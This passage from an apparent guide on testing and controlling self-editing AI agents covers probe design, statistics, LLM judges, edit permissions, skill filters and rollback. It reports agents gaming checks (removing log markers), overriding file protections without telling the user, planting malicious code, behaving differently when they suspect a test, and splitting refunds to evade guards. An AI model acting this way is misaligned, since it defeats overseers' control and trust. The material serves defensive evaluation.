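3. Choose probes (test requests) that played no part in the agent's learning. Some should ask for things the agent ought to refuse, some should offer a risky shortcut, and some should set two interests against each other.
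4. Run every probe with an empty state, with the current state, with neutral text of the same length, and with entries drawn at random from the agent's own store. Run the current state twice.
5. Compare the outcomes request by request, as well as on average.
6. Repeat the test on a schedule and after any unusual reward.

In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues used a similar design on office assistants. They fed each assistant a stream of past work, stopped every 200 interactions, and put the same 40 requests to a read-only copy of its memory. They kept the requests fixed because violations can also increase when the work changes. They had seen this when an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, an energy company then close to collapse. Violations increased both with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive.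 For the same reason, an operator who counts incidents in live traffic can't tell whether the agent or its work has changed.

For the kitchenware agent, the assessor might ask for another customer's address as a refusal probe, and request a refund with an order number but no postcode as a risk probe. For a trade-off probe, the assessor could send the complaint about the loud grinder many times, changing only the grinder's price, and record the price at which the agent stops offering a refund. If that price rises from 10 to 45 euros, the agent now gives more weight to the customer's mood. Each probe should include any limit that applies, so that a false note about the limit can't explain the result.

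Every harmful probe also needs a harmless version. An agent that refuses more of both has become more cautious in general, or less able, and may be no better at telling them apart. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, pairs each hazardous task with a version without the hazard. If the model declines the hazardous task, a simulated operator challenges the refusal up to three times without adding information about the danger. An assessor can do the same to find out whether a refusal holds.

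### What each control rules out

| Compare the current state with | Explanation ruled out |
|---|---|
| The same state, run again | The outputs vary by chance |
| An empty state | The model already behaved this way |
| Neutral text of equal length | Any long prompt has this effect |
| Random entries from the store | Any of the agent's notes have this effect, relevant or not |

An assessor who finds that an agent's responses to eight requests in a hundred have changed after an edit needs a repeat run of the unedited agent to see how many change without one. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, re-ran unchanged memory systems on the same questions, and between 2.4% and 10.8% of the outcomes flipped. In one system, a third of the failures became correct answers while the overall score moved by less than four points. These questions were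 about past conversations, so the rates may differ for refusals.

Testers can also compare the empty-state runs over time. If the agent behaves differently with an empty state in June than it did in January, something other than its notes has changed, such as the model or a tool.

Neutral text can change the result considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' study of harmless skills, Qwen3-30B took unsafe actions on 22.8% of AgentHarm's harmful requests with no skills, 9.9% with neutral text, 16.8% with random skills and 30.7% with matching skills. The matching skills seem to add 7.9 percentage points compared with no skills, but 20.8 compared with neutral text of the same length. Chance accounts for some of this because there were only 101 requests, but comparing only with no skills would have given a misleadingly small estimate of the matching skills' effect.

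Random entries can also hide a change. If an agent has written "keep the customer happy" into most of its notes, a random sample will contain the same advice as the relevant ones, so the assessor should also compare the random entries with the neutral text. When an agent loads its whole notes file every session, there is no retrieval to randomise, and the assessor can instead use notes from another agent in the same job.

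### What to count

Counting only completed harm misses many cases where an agent has stopped refusing harmful requests, such as when it opens a stranger's account but fails to move the money. Zhang and colleagues found 50 runs that became unsafe when the agent had skills, and in 24 of them the agent did not complete the harmful request.

The unsafe action rate includes those runs but excludes actions that a guard blocks, so with a guard in place it measures the whole system rather than the agent alone. To find out whether the agent has changed, the assessor should also log the calls the agent proposes, including those the guard blocks. The assessor should count refusals separately, to tell whether the agent has become more willing to take unsafe actions or more skilled at carrying them out.

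An agent's answers about what it would do are a poor guide to its behavior, though asking is quicker. Alt gave six models the same eleven tasks, both as chat questions about an imaginary robot and as tasks to carry out with a simulated robot arm. The models took the unsafe action in 14% of hazardous tasks in chat and 47% with the arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 80%, while the three closed-weight models showed no measurable increase. Across all settings, models had flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes, so a questionnaire about hazards would have given a reassuring result.

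The UK AI Security Institute saw the same gap in a far more capable model. In July 2026, during one of its security tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software used by real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

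### Fifty runs one way and eleven the other

Zhang and colleagues also compared individual requests. The counts below come from 316 harmful requests and match the rates they report for Qwen3-30B.

| | Safe with skills | Unsafe with skills |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe without skills** | 101 | 50 |
| **Unsafe without skills** | 11 | 154 |

In 255 cases the outcome was the same both times, so the evidence lies in the other 61. If skills made no difference, chance would move runs in both directions equally often, and about 30 of the 61 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

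(50 − 11)² / (50 + 11) = 39² / 61 ≈ 24.9

When there is no real effect, this number exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of tests and reaches 24.9 in fewer than one in a million. Comparing the two totals, 165 and 204 unsafe runs, without pairing gives only 9.9 on the equivalent test, because the large differences between requests add noise that pairing removes.

The net change of 39 requests, or 12.3% of the total, is a fairer figure than the third of safe runs that became unsafe (50 of 151). Some of those 50 would have changed on a second attempt anyway, and the 11 runs that changed from unsafe to safe give a rough idea of how many. The rates that Al-Tawaha and colleagues report may be somewhat high for the same reason. They counted a violation as caused by memory if the matching run without memory was safe, and did not subtract cases that went the other way. They did require the unsafe content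 to be traceable to a memory, which removes some of the chance results.

The total also hides differences between the benchmarks. In the household simulation, 28 runs became unsafe and 5 became safe. For computer use, the counts were 8 and 0. For misuse of online services, they were 14 and 6, which gives a statistic of only 3.2, so that benchmark alone would not have been enough to establish a change in this model.

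### How many runs

Suppose the agent acts unsafely on 5% of probes with an empty state, and the operator wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and p̄ for their average, the number of runs needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

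For 5% and 10%, the numerator is about 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so n is about 435. Detecting larger changes takes far fewer runs.

| Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 1% | 5% | 285 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 1% | 45% | 14 |

The change in the last row is about as large as the fall in SE-Agent's refusals after three rounds of bug fixing. Pairing also reduces the sample needed. If 7% of requests change for the worse and 2% for the better, still a net rise of five points, about 280 pairs are enough.

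An agent can complete 100 independent runs without a failure and still have an unsafe rate near 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 2.95%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one probe are not. If an agent always refuses to reveal an address, asking 29 times adds almost nothing to asking once. Running fifteen probes 29 times each gives 435 runs, but these may contain little more information than fifteen runs. Alt therefore treats the task as the unit of evidence. Unsafe actions rose from chat to simulator in all eleven tasks. If each task had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all eleven moving in the same direction would have been 2 in 2,048. An assessor with a fixed budget should add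 more probes before adding more repeats.

### How often to test

Shao and colleagues simulated a service agent whose safety collapsed at round 60. It would have passed a test at round 50, and it showed no downward trend before the collapse. When safety can collapse this suddenly, the interval between tests depends on how many bad decisions the operator can tolerate. If an agent answers 40 messages a day and is tested monthly, it will answer about 600 messages on average between a collapse at a random time and the next test, and 1,200 at worst.

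Change can also come early. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents after every 20 steps of learning from harmless tasks and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose sharply at the start and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Operators should therefore start testing within the first few dozen tasks and shouldn't wait for a decline in safety to correct itself.

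Running 435 probes after every edit would be expensive, but fewer are enough to detect a collapse. Suppose an agent normally acts unsafely on 5% of probes, and a quick test of 30 varied probes raises an alarm at five or more unsafe results. The test will raise a false alarm about 1.6% of the time. If the unsafe rate rises to 50%, the test will almost never miss the change, but if it rises only to 10%, the test will miss it more than four times in five. A sensible plan would be to run the quick test whenever the saved state changes and the full test once a month.

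An unusual reward is also a reason to test the agent, since a well-rated refund seems to have triggered the collapse in the service simulation. Examples include a top rating after an exception to policy, a poor rating after a correct refusal, and a sudden perfect score. An operator can also stage these rewards on a copy of the agent. *MemEvoBench* (2026) does this over three rounds of related requests, with a simulated user who approves of risky shortcuts and complains about safe answers that have a downside. Each answer enters the copy's memory before the next round. If the copy starts taking shortcuts by the third round, the operator finds out before real customers can teach the deployed agent to do the same.

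### Tracing a change to one entry

If an agent begins to respond unsafely to a request it used to handle safely, the assessor can look for the note responsible by removing one entry at a time and rerunning the request. Reading the notes is less reliable. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One looks odd and closely matches the request but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent stops sending the user's credentials to the attacker only when the routine memory is changed.

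Deleting an entry has side effects. The prompt gets shorter, and the search may fetch another memory to fill the gap. Pan and colleagues replace the entry instead. Their procedure for one memory is as follows:

1. Restore the agent, its tools and its surroundings to the moment before an action.
2. Let it continue with all its memories.
3. Restore the same moment again. Have a model rewrite one memory so that the suspected instruction is gone but the harmless facts remain, and let the agent continue with the same random seed.
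4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a policy violation, or allowed a failed task to succeed.
5. Repeat the pair three times and keep each of the four answers that wins a majority.

Replaying every memory is too slow for a live service, so Pan and colleagues used the results to train a small model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, that predicts the four answers before the agent acts. They trained and tested it on three collections of planted memories, covering medical records, driving and a wider mix of attacks called MPBench. On MPBench, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of the retrieved memories were to blame. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the other memories, DriftGuard caught 55% of those to blame. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, caught 40%.

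Out of 1,000 memories on that benchmark, DriftGuard would flag about 23 of the 41 that were at fault and 96 that were not. Only about one flag in five would be right, so an operator should treat a flag as a reason to replay the case, not as proof. Rewriting flagged memories still worked well as a defence on another benchmark. For attacks that lie dormant until a trigger appears, it cut the success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% and added about a second and a half per task.

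An assessor can use the replays without the trained predictor, because an audit can run overnight. In the skills study, each request retrieved three skills. Checking the 50 runs that became unsafe would take 450 replays with a changed skill (50 runs × 3 skills × 3 repeats) and 150 with the original skills (50 runs × 3 repeats). Three repeats seem to be enough, since Pan and colleagues saw no improvement with four or five.

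The method can fail when several notes have the same effect. Suppose the kitchenware agent has written both "Offer a refund early when a customer is upset" and "Refunds earn five stars", and either is enough to make it offer a refund. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, so a search that replaces one note at a time misses both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture such interactions. The assessor can replace half the notes at once, then narrow down whichever half matters, or start from an empty state and add notes one by one. The results also come from memories that attackers had planted, whereas an agent's own notes may each contribute a little, with no single note responsible.

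### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching the transcripts for remarks about testing would therefore miss nearly all the cases in which the model recognised a test.

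It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the model's audit transcripts. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company did not estimate the effect's size or direction. In Alt's benchmark, 24% of the episodes in which one model suspected a test were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other episodes. Awareness may have made that model more careful, but the model may also have been more suspicious of tasks with an obvious hazard, which it would have declined anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats detecting a test and acting on that knowledge as separate questions.

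If a model is equally suspicious of being tested in every condition, the difference between conditions is still informative. But an agent may be more likely to suspect a test when its memory is empty than when it holds months of notes about real customers. It might refuse more often with an empty memory only because of that suspicion, and the assessor would wrongly attribute the difference to the notes. Random entries help because they look as real as the relevant ones.

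Realistic probes reduce the problem further. An assessor can take a recorded request and change one detail, such as the name on the account. Alt found that models often suspected a test when the hazard appeared immediately, so he put one or two ordinary tasks before it. Misbehavior should still count against an agent that remarks that the situation is only a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

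### Judges that make mistakes

With thousands of runs to score, most assessors use another model as the judge, and its errors distort the rates in a predictable way. Let θ be the true unsafe rate, q₁ the share of unsafe runs that the judge catches, and q₀ the share of safe runs that it correctly passes. The rate it reports will average

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Take a judge that catches 90% of unsafe runs and passes 95% of safe ones. If the true rate rises from 2% to 10%, the reported rate rises from 6.7% to 13.5%. A fivefold increase looks like a doubling, because false alarms make up most of the first figure. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend reversing the formula:

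θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the second figure, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.10, the true rate. The assessor has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from runs that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that for a fairly poor judge (q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9) and a reported rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled examples to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points, which is too wide to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

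A self-editing agent's edits can also change how it writes, and this can change how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's notes make it chattier, and the judge now wrongly flags 9% of safe runs instead of 5%. The reported rate rises by almost four points, although the agent's conduct is the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a single set of corrections can fail when the judge's errors differ between the systems it compares. People should therefore label a sample from every condition, without knowing which condition each run came from. The judge shouldn't know either, and Zhang and colleagues withheld both the skills and the condition from theirs.

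A judge's consistency is no substitute for checking it against human labels. When Fang and colleagues had a judge score the same answers twice, only 0.4% of the verdicts changed, but the judge could have made the same mistakes both times. Even high agreement with human labels can leave too much error. The judge in the office-assistant study agreed with them about 91% of the time, and the remaining 9% is larger than many of the changes an assessor hopes to detect.

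Some violations can be detected without a judge. In a second experiment, on OpenClaw and a similar platform, Al-Tawaha and colleagues put unique strings in files of passwords and settings. They counted a violation whenever one of these strings appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in its log of tool calls. The violation rate rose with the amount of harmless memory in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the exposure. There were only 20 tasks, so a rate of 10% means two tasks. The kitchenware shop could check refunds in the same way, since its payment records show the amount, the date and whether a supervisor approved the refund.

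## Deciding which edits may be saved

The tests in the previous section detect a change once the agent is working with the edit. An operator can also step in earlier, when the agent tries to save the edit. To do this, the operator must decide, for each item in the inventory, whether the agent may write to it and what must happen before an edit takes effect.

### Five levels of permission

| Permission | What speaks for it | Drawback |
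|---|---|---|
| No writing | The text stays as people approved it | The agent can't correct a mistake in it |
| Append only | The agent can't alter or lose earlier text | A new line can contradict an old one |
| Writing after human review | A person can ask whether anybody wanted the change | It takes staff time |
| Writing after an automated check | It is quick and treats every edit alike | It misses whatever it doesn't measure |
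| Free writing | The agent learns without delay | Nothing stops a bad edit |

A file system can enforce some of these choices. YoloFS, presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), lets a user set one of five policies for each path: allow everything, ask before any access, ask only before writes, allow only reads, or block all access. The nearest rule applies, so a user can protect a whole folder and then open one subfolder. If the user doesn't answer a request in time, YoloFS denies it.

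Append-only files rule out the context collapse seen with Dynamic Cheatsheet. They work well for records of what happened, because the original wording stays available for checking later summaries. They protect instructions less well, because an agent can still weaken the 30-day rule by adding "Late returns are fine if the customer explains."

A looser option is to let the agent change old entries, but only one at a time. *EMMA* (2026), a system that learns workflows for several agents, does this and also keeps the memory within a fixed size. When the guards reject an edit, they return the reason and the model tries again. If the rejections continue, the memory stays unchanged. Returning the reason helps when an edit is in the wrong format. After a safety rejection, it could teach the model to reword the same edit until it passes, so an operator may prefer to send edits rejected for safety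 to a person.

Human review makes most sense where a bad edit would do serious harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for any skill that an agent will use in healthcare, finance or law. Shao and colleagues recommend it whenever an agent tries to modify its fundamental goals or safety constraints. That rule is sound but easy to apply too narrowly. An edit such as "Offer a refund early when a customer is upset" could escape review because it mentions neither a goal nor a constraint. It is safer to select edits for review by what they could affect, such as payments, personal data or whether the agent needs approval to act.

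The same guide suggests letting an agent build skills only from tools it is already approved to use, so that its new skills can't exceed its original scope. This rule would not have stopped the kitchenware agent's refund script, which uses two approved tools but skips the postcode check.

### What an automated check should contain

In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues separate the estimated usefulness of a proposed edit δ, written û(δ), from the evidence that it is safe and authorised, written c(δ). An acceptance test built on this distinction saves δ only if both are satisfactory. GEPA's test uses only û. The line about early refunds has a good û, because a customer gave the exchange five stars, but it fails c because nobody at the shop authorised it. Chen and colleagues add that passing c shows only that an edit complies with the controls somebody has set up. A script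 that ignores postcodes therefore passes if no control covers them.

*ETA* (2026), which describes agents that control robots, gives a fuller version of c. Its runtime accepts an update only if the update passes four gates:

1. Fixed code checks the update against the contracts for tools and safety.
2. An isolated review examines it.
3. The agent repeats the same task with the update.
4. The agent attempts other tasks, held back for this purpose, with and without the update.

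No update may redefine a basic tool or bypass a safety check, however well it performs. For the refund script, the first gate could be a few lines of code that reject any script that issues a refund without comparing postcodes. *SKILL.nb* (2026) also prefers such fixed checks to a model's verdict, which can vary between runs. Persuasive wording also has no effect on fixed checks, but someone has to think of the rule and be able to write it as code.

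The tasks in the last two gates should include requests the agent ought to refuse. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends replays, adversarial tests and regression checks on both hazardous and harmless tasks before an update goes live. Without the harmless tasks, an edit that made the agent refuse everything would pass.

Small test sets make such a gate unreliable. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran an unchanged agent package twice on sets of 10 to 14 tasks, and the scores differed by up to 12 points. The measured effect of each of the 18 edits that its gate rejected was compatible with no effect. The accepted edits broke 4 of the 42 tasks (9.5%) that the agent had previously solved at every attempt, whereas rerunning the unchanged package broke 25.9% of such tasks. An edit is unlikely to make an agent that much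 steadier, so the gate probably favoured versions that had been lucky in testing. These were tests of ability, but a safety test with a dozen probes would be just as noisy.

Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small changes add up. Suppose ten edits each raise the unsafe rate by two points, taking it from 5% to 25%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the first increase would take about 2,200 runs per condition, while detecting the full increase would take about 50. The check should therefore compare each new version with the last one that people approved, as well as with the one before it.

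Testing edits in batches reduces false alarms. The quick test of 30 probes described earlier raises a false alarm about 1.6% of the time. If an agent saves ten edits a day and each is tested separately, a false alarm would occur roughly every six days. Testing the day's edits together each night would reduce that to one every two months. When a batch fails, however, the operator has to search it for the edit responsible.

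The edits need to be stored separately until the test has run. Ding and colleagues propose a quarantined tier for new records, which become live only after a check that their source is trustworthy and their authority is still current. They also require that summarising or reorganising live records not change which decisions those records permit. Under that rule, the assistant in the earlier example could not have shortened its notes to "Book travel without asking". Lam and colleagues likewise argue for consistency and access checks before an agent consolidates its memory, and for keeping those checks separate from the process that updates the memory.

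### Keeping the test and its logs out of reach

None of this works if the agent can edit the test or the records the test uses. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its log markers got a perfect score without changing the checker, because the checker relied on those logs.

Agents can also change permission settings. In one case from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a coding agent found that a file was read-only, removed the protection and finished its edit without telling the user. File permissions therefore don't reliably stop an agent whose own account can change them. In YoloFS, only the user can change the rules or answer permission requests. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents edit the user's project and data folders freely but requires approval before they write anywhere else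 in the home directory. Its developers treat the agent's own configuration as especially sensitive because editing it could change the agent's permissions.

In practice, the agent should run under an account that cannot write to any of the following:

- the program that saves or refuses edits, and the permission rules it applies
- the test requests and the expected results
- the judge model's instructions
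- the log of proposed edits, test results and tool calls

The agent shouldn't be able to read the test requests either. If it could, it might save notes on how to answer those requests, and the test would no longer represent its ordinary work.

Shao and colleagues recommend an immutable log of every self-modification. The log should also include edits that the test rejected. If an agent proposes some version of "refund early" eleven times in a month, the operator learns that the ratings are pushing it toward early refunds, even though the notes file contains none of those edits.

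A person or system other than the agent also has to judge the edit. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives a cautious version of this principle, that the mechanism that proposes an update should not be its only evaluator. Running the same model again with a new instruction provides only weak independence, because a model that overlooked the postcode when writing a script may overlook it again when reviewing it.

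### References, not rules

The easiest remedy is to change how the scaffold presents the saved state, without editing the state itself. Shao and colleagues tried this on SE-Agent, the coding agent whose refusals had dropped sharply after three rounds of bug fixing. They added an instruction that the memories were for reference only, followed by "You must make an independent decision based on the current context."

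| | Without memory | With memory | With memory and the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The instruction restored 20 of the 72 refusals the agent had lost on the requests for malicious code. In the staged cases, it cut harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%.

In the only test of whether the instruction made the agent less capable, SE-Agent solved 60% of 50 software problems both with and without it, though a sample this small could hide a moderate loss. Shao and colleagues also say they combined the instruction with warnings suited to the context, such as a request to pay attention to safety when writing code. Some of the improvement may come from the mention of safety rather than from the changed status of the memories.

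An operator should add such an instruction because doing so takes almost no effort. But the instruction sits in the same context as the memories, so the model has to weigh one against the other on every request. Shao and colleagues conclude that the instruction treats only the symptoms and that the presence of memory can still alter the agent's decisions.

### SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a filter for the skills an agent learns. It wraps around an existing method for learning skills and acts both when the agent saves a skill and when it later uses one.

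1. The learning method proposes a skill.
2. A model acting as critic reads the skill and its history. It returns a risk score ρ between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
3. A second model call, the deleter, cuts those passages or narrows a rule that is too general. It may not add anything. The critic then scores the result, and the two steps can repeat once.
4. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original goes into the library with the critic's findings attached.
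5. When a later task needs a skill, the system ranks candidates by u − ρ, where u is the skill's estimated usefulness. A skill with u = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1 scores 0.6, and beats a more useful but riskier one with u = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, which scores 0.4.
6. If a task ends in harm, every skill retrieved for it gets a mark. A skill retires after two marks, or if its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires if it proves to be of little use.

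In the earlier Git hook example, the deleter could remove the step that sends settings files to an outside address and leave the rest of the procedure intact. Because it can only cut or narrow, it is unlikely to introduce a fault, and a person can check its work by comparing the versions before and after the edit.

The same restriction means that it cannot repair an omission. The fault in the kitchenware agent's refund skill is a missing postcode check, so there is no unsafe sentence to delete. The critic looks for checks that an earlier version of the skill contained, but its instructions also tell it not to penalise the mere absence of precautions. If the first version lacked the postcode check, SafeEvolve would probably let the skill through. The skill would then be retired only after somebody had recognised two bad refunds as harm.

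Step 4 also lets a skill into the library when the deleter fails to repair it, so SafeEvolve isn't a strict acceptance test. The operator depends on ranking and retirement to keep such a skill out of use.

Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. As before, half the tasks in the learning phase were malicious, and the agent then faced harmless tasks in a new session. These are the averages for that session:

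| Protection | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by more than four fifths but lowered the agent's task completion rate by 12.7 points. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, is designed to keep more of the useful work. Before accepting a repair to a skill, it replays a small set of harmless tasks, and if the repaired skill does worse, it puts the original in a reversible quarantine. It also handles a risky skill in steps, first lowering its rank, then quarantining it, and retiring it only as a last resort. With the variant, the completion rate was only 1.3 points lower than with no protection, but harm was 1.3 points higher than with plain SafeEvolve,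 and the operator has to pay for the replays.

SafeEvolve looks less impressive beside the bottom two rows of the table. The "usefulness only" version intervened at the same points, but it had no safety information and repaired nothing. It only dropped skills that didn't help. That alone cut harm to 8.0%, and the agent completed more tasks. SecureClaw, a rule-based tool for hardening OpenClaw, allowed almost as little harm as SafeEvolve and kept far more useful work. With 150 tasks in each row, SafeEvolve's 4.0% is six harmful tasks and SecureClaw's 4.7% is seven, so the test can't show which is safer.

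With the EvoSkill learning method, dropping useless skills was enough to reduce the number of harmful tasks from 21 to zero. With the AutoSkill method, doing the same left 12, one more than with no protection, while SafeEvolve left five. Safety information therefore seems to matter most when unsafe skills are also useful, because a filter based only on usefulness will keep them.

Much of the drop in completed tasks under SafeEvolve comes from retiring skills. When the researchers turned off safety-based retirement, completed tasks rose from 40.7% to 60.7% and harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, although the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often. One likely reason for the drop is that step 6 marks every skill retrieved for a harmful task, including those that had nothing to do with the harm. An operator could avoid retiring some of these unrelated skills by first replaying the task with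 one skill changed at a time, as in the previous section.

### Checking actions before they run

SafeEvolve only slightly reduced the share of malicious tasks that agents carried out during learning, from 70.4% without it to 66.0% with it. A filter on saved skills limits how far harm spreads, but the agent can still carry out a harmful request the first time it receives one.

In their study of harmless skills, Zhang and colleagues put a fixed checker between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, the checker reads the request, the history and the proposed call, then either allows the call or blocks it and ends the run. The checker doesn't change the skills, which stay in the context. The results below are for Qwen3-30B with skills.

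| Benchmark | Unsafe action rate, no guard | With guard | Harmless tasks completed, no guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| AgentHarm | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| LPS-Bench | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The guard lowered the unsafe action rate by 23.8 to 46.2 points. It also lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by 2.7 to 7.7 points, but the guarded agent with skills still completed slightly more of them than an unguarded agent without skills. The guard removed most of the risk that skills added. In the household simulation, skills raised the unsafe action rate by 15.4 points without the guard and by 5.3 points with it. Even so, the guarded agent took an unsafe action on 44% of the harmful household requests, so a guard can't be the only protection.

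These figures aren't directly comparable with SafeEvolve's, because Zhang and colleagues counted unsafe actions on harmful requests, whereas Mao and colleagues counted harm on harmless requests after the agent had learned from malicious ones. The two remedies also catch different faults. The skills in the guard study were ordinary procedures, such as how to edit and post a picture, so a critic looking for unsafe passages would find nothing to mark. They were dangerous only because of the request, and the guard has access to the request when it makes its decision.

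By contrast, a guard would allow every refund caused by the note about early refunds, because each one is small, within policy and hard to fault on its own. A person who reads the note can see at once that it changes how the shop treats every upset customer. Reviewing the note also takes a minute and is done once, while a guard has to judge every tool call for as long as the agent runs.

Using both can teach the agent to get around blocks. If the update rule treats a blocked run as a mistake to learn from, the agent may save a lesson on how to avoid the block, such as splitting an 80-euro refund into two payments of 40. Blocked runs should go to the operator's log and stay out of the material the agent learns from.

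### A decision table for the kitchenware agent

The shop needs a different rule for each item, because locking everything could also block legitimate updates. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) instructed OpenClaw agents to protect their own files, and legitimate updates fell by 93%.

The agent's notes file is the hardest to set a rule for because it mixes facts with advice. The simplest solution is to split it in two. The agent may add facts about the outside world after an automated check, but a member of staff should review advice on how to treat customers before it is saved. The agent shouldn't decide which file a note belongs in, because a note worded as a fact can still influence how it treats customers. For example, "Upset customers leave five stars after an early refund" could encourage it to give early refunds. A separate check should send a person any note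 that mentions refunds, approvals, identity or ratings, along with anything it can't classify. It should also refuse any statement about the shop's rules that came from a customer.

The workload is manageable. If the agent answers 40 messages a day and proposes a note after one in four, it proposes ten notes a day. If six are plain facts, someone has to read only the other four, each a short line shown beside the conversation it came from.

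| Item | Permission | Proposed edit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy file | No writing | "Refunds up to 80 euros need no approval." | Refuse. Staff must make this change themselves. |
| Notes: facts | Append after an automated check | "Carrier tracking runs about a day behind." | Save, with the order it came from and a date to check it again. |
| Notes: advice | Human review | "Offer a refund early when a customer is upset." | Reject. It came from one rating, and nobody at the shop asked for it. |
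| Persona file | Human review | "Use shorter sentences." | Accept. It changes only the tone. |
| Saved scripts | Automated check, then human review if the script handles money or customer data | A script that finds an order and refunds it in one step | Reject. In testing, it paid out when the customer gave the wrong postcode. |
| Draft replies | Free writing | A half-finished answer about a toaster | Save. The scaffold empties the folder every night. |
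| Refund tool, acceptance test, permission rules and logs | No writing | "Skip the postcode test, because it fails too often." | Refuse and alert staff. |

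## Undoing edits

Some bad edits will get past any acceptance test, and the operator then has to remove them. This is easier when the weights are frozen, because everything the agent has learned since its release is in files. An operator who kept an earlier copy of all of them can restore the agent to its earlier state. In practice, people often restore only one file.

### When earlier behaviour comes back

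After t tasks, the agent acts according to π_θ(action | task, s_t). If the weights θ haven't changed and the operator replaces s_t with a saved copy of s_0, the next call uses π_θ(action | task, s_0), which gives the same probabilities as at release. Nothing that happened in between affects it, because text influences a frozen model only while the scaffold loads it. Tallam (2026) notes in *Layered Mutability* that restoring a hosted model's original prompt and clearing its memory produces a request byte-for-byte identical to the original. Retrained models are harder to repair. Shao and colleagues tried extra safety training on one, and it barely helped.

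Earlier behaviour returns only if all of these conditions hold:

- The weights and the software that runs them are the same. An operator who uses a hosted model depends on the provider for this. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* warns that the company's own configuration changes can alter outputs, and describes a "system fingerprint" that helps users track them.
- The operator has restored everything the agent could write, including skills, scripts, working files, search indexes and any editable part of the scaffold.
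- The scaffold has loaded the restored files. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites a bug report about Claude's command-line tool, which did not reload files such as `SOUL.md` when it resumed a session. An old conversation may also contain text from before the rollback, so the agent should start a new session.
- The fixed instructions, tool descriptions and sampling settings are the same, and the tools return the same results for the same task.

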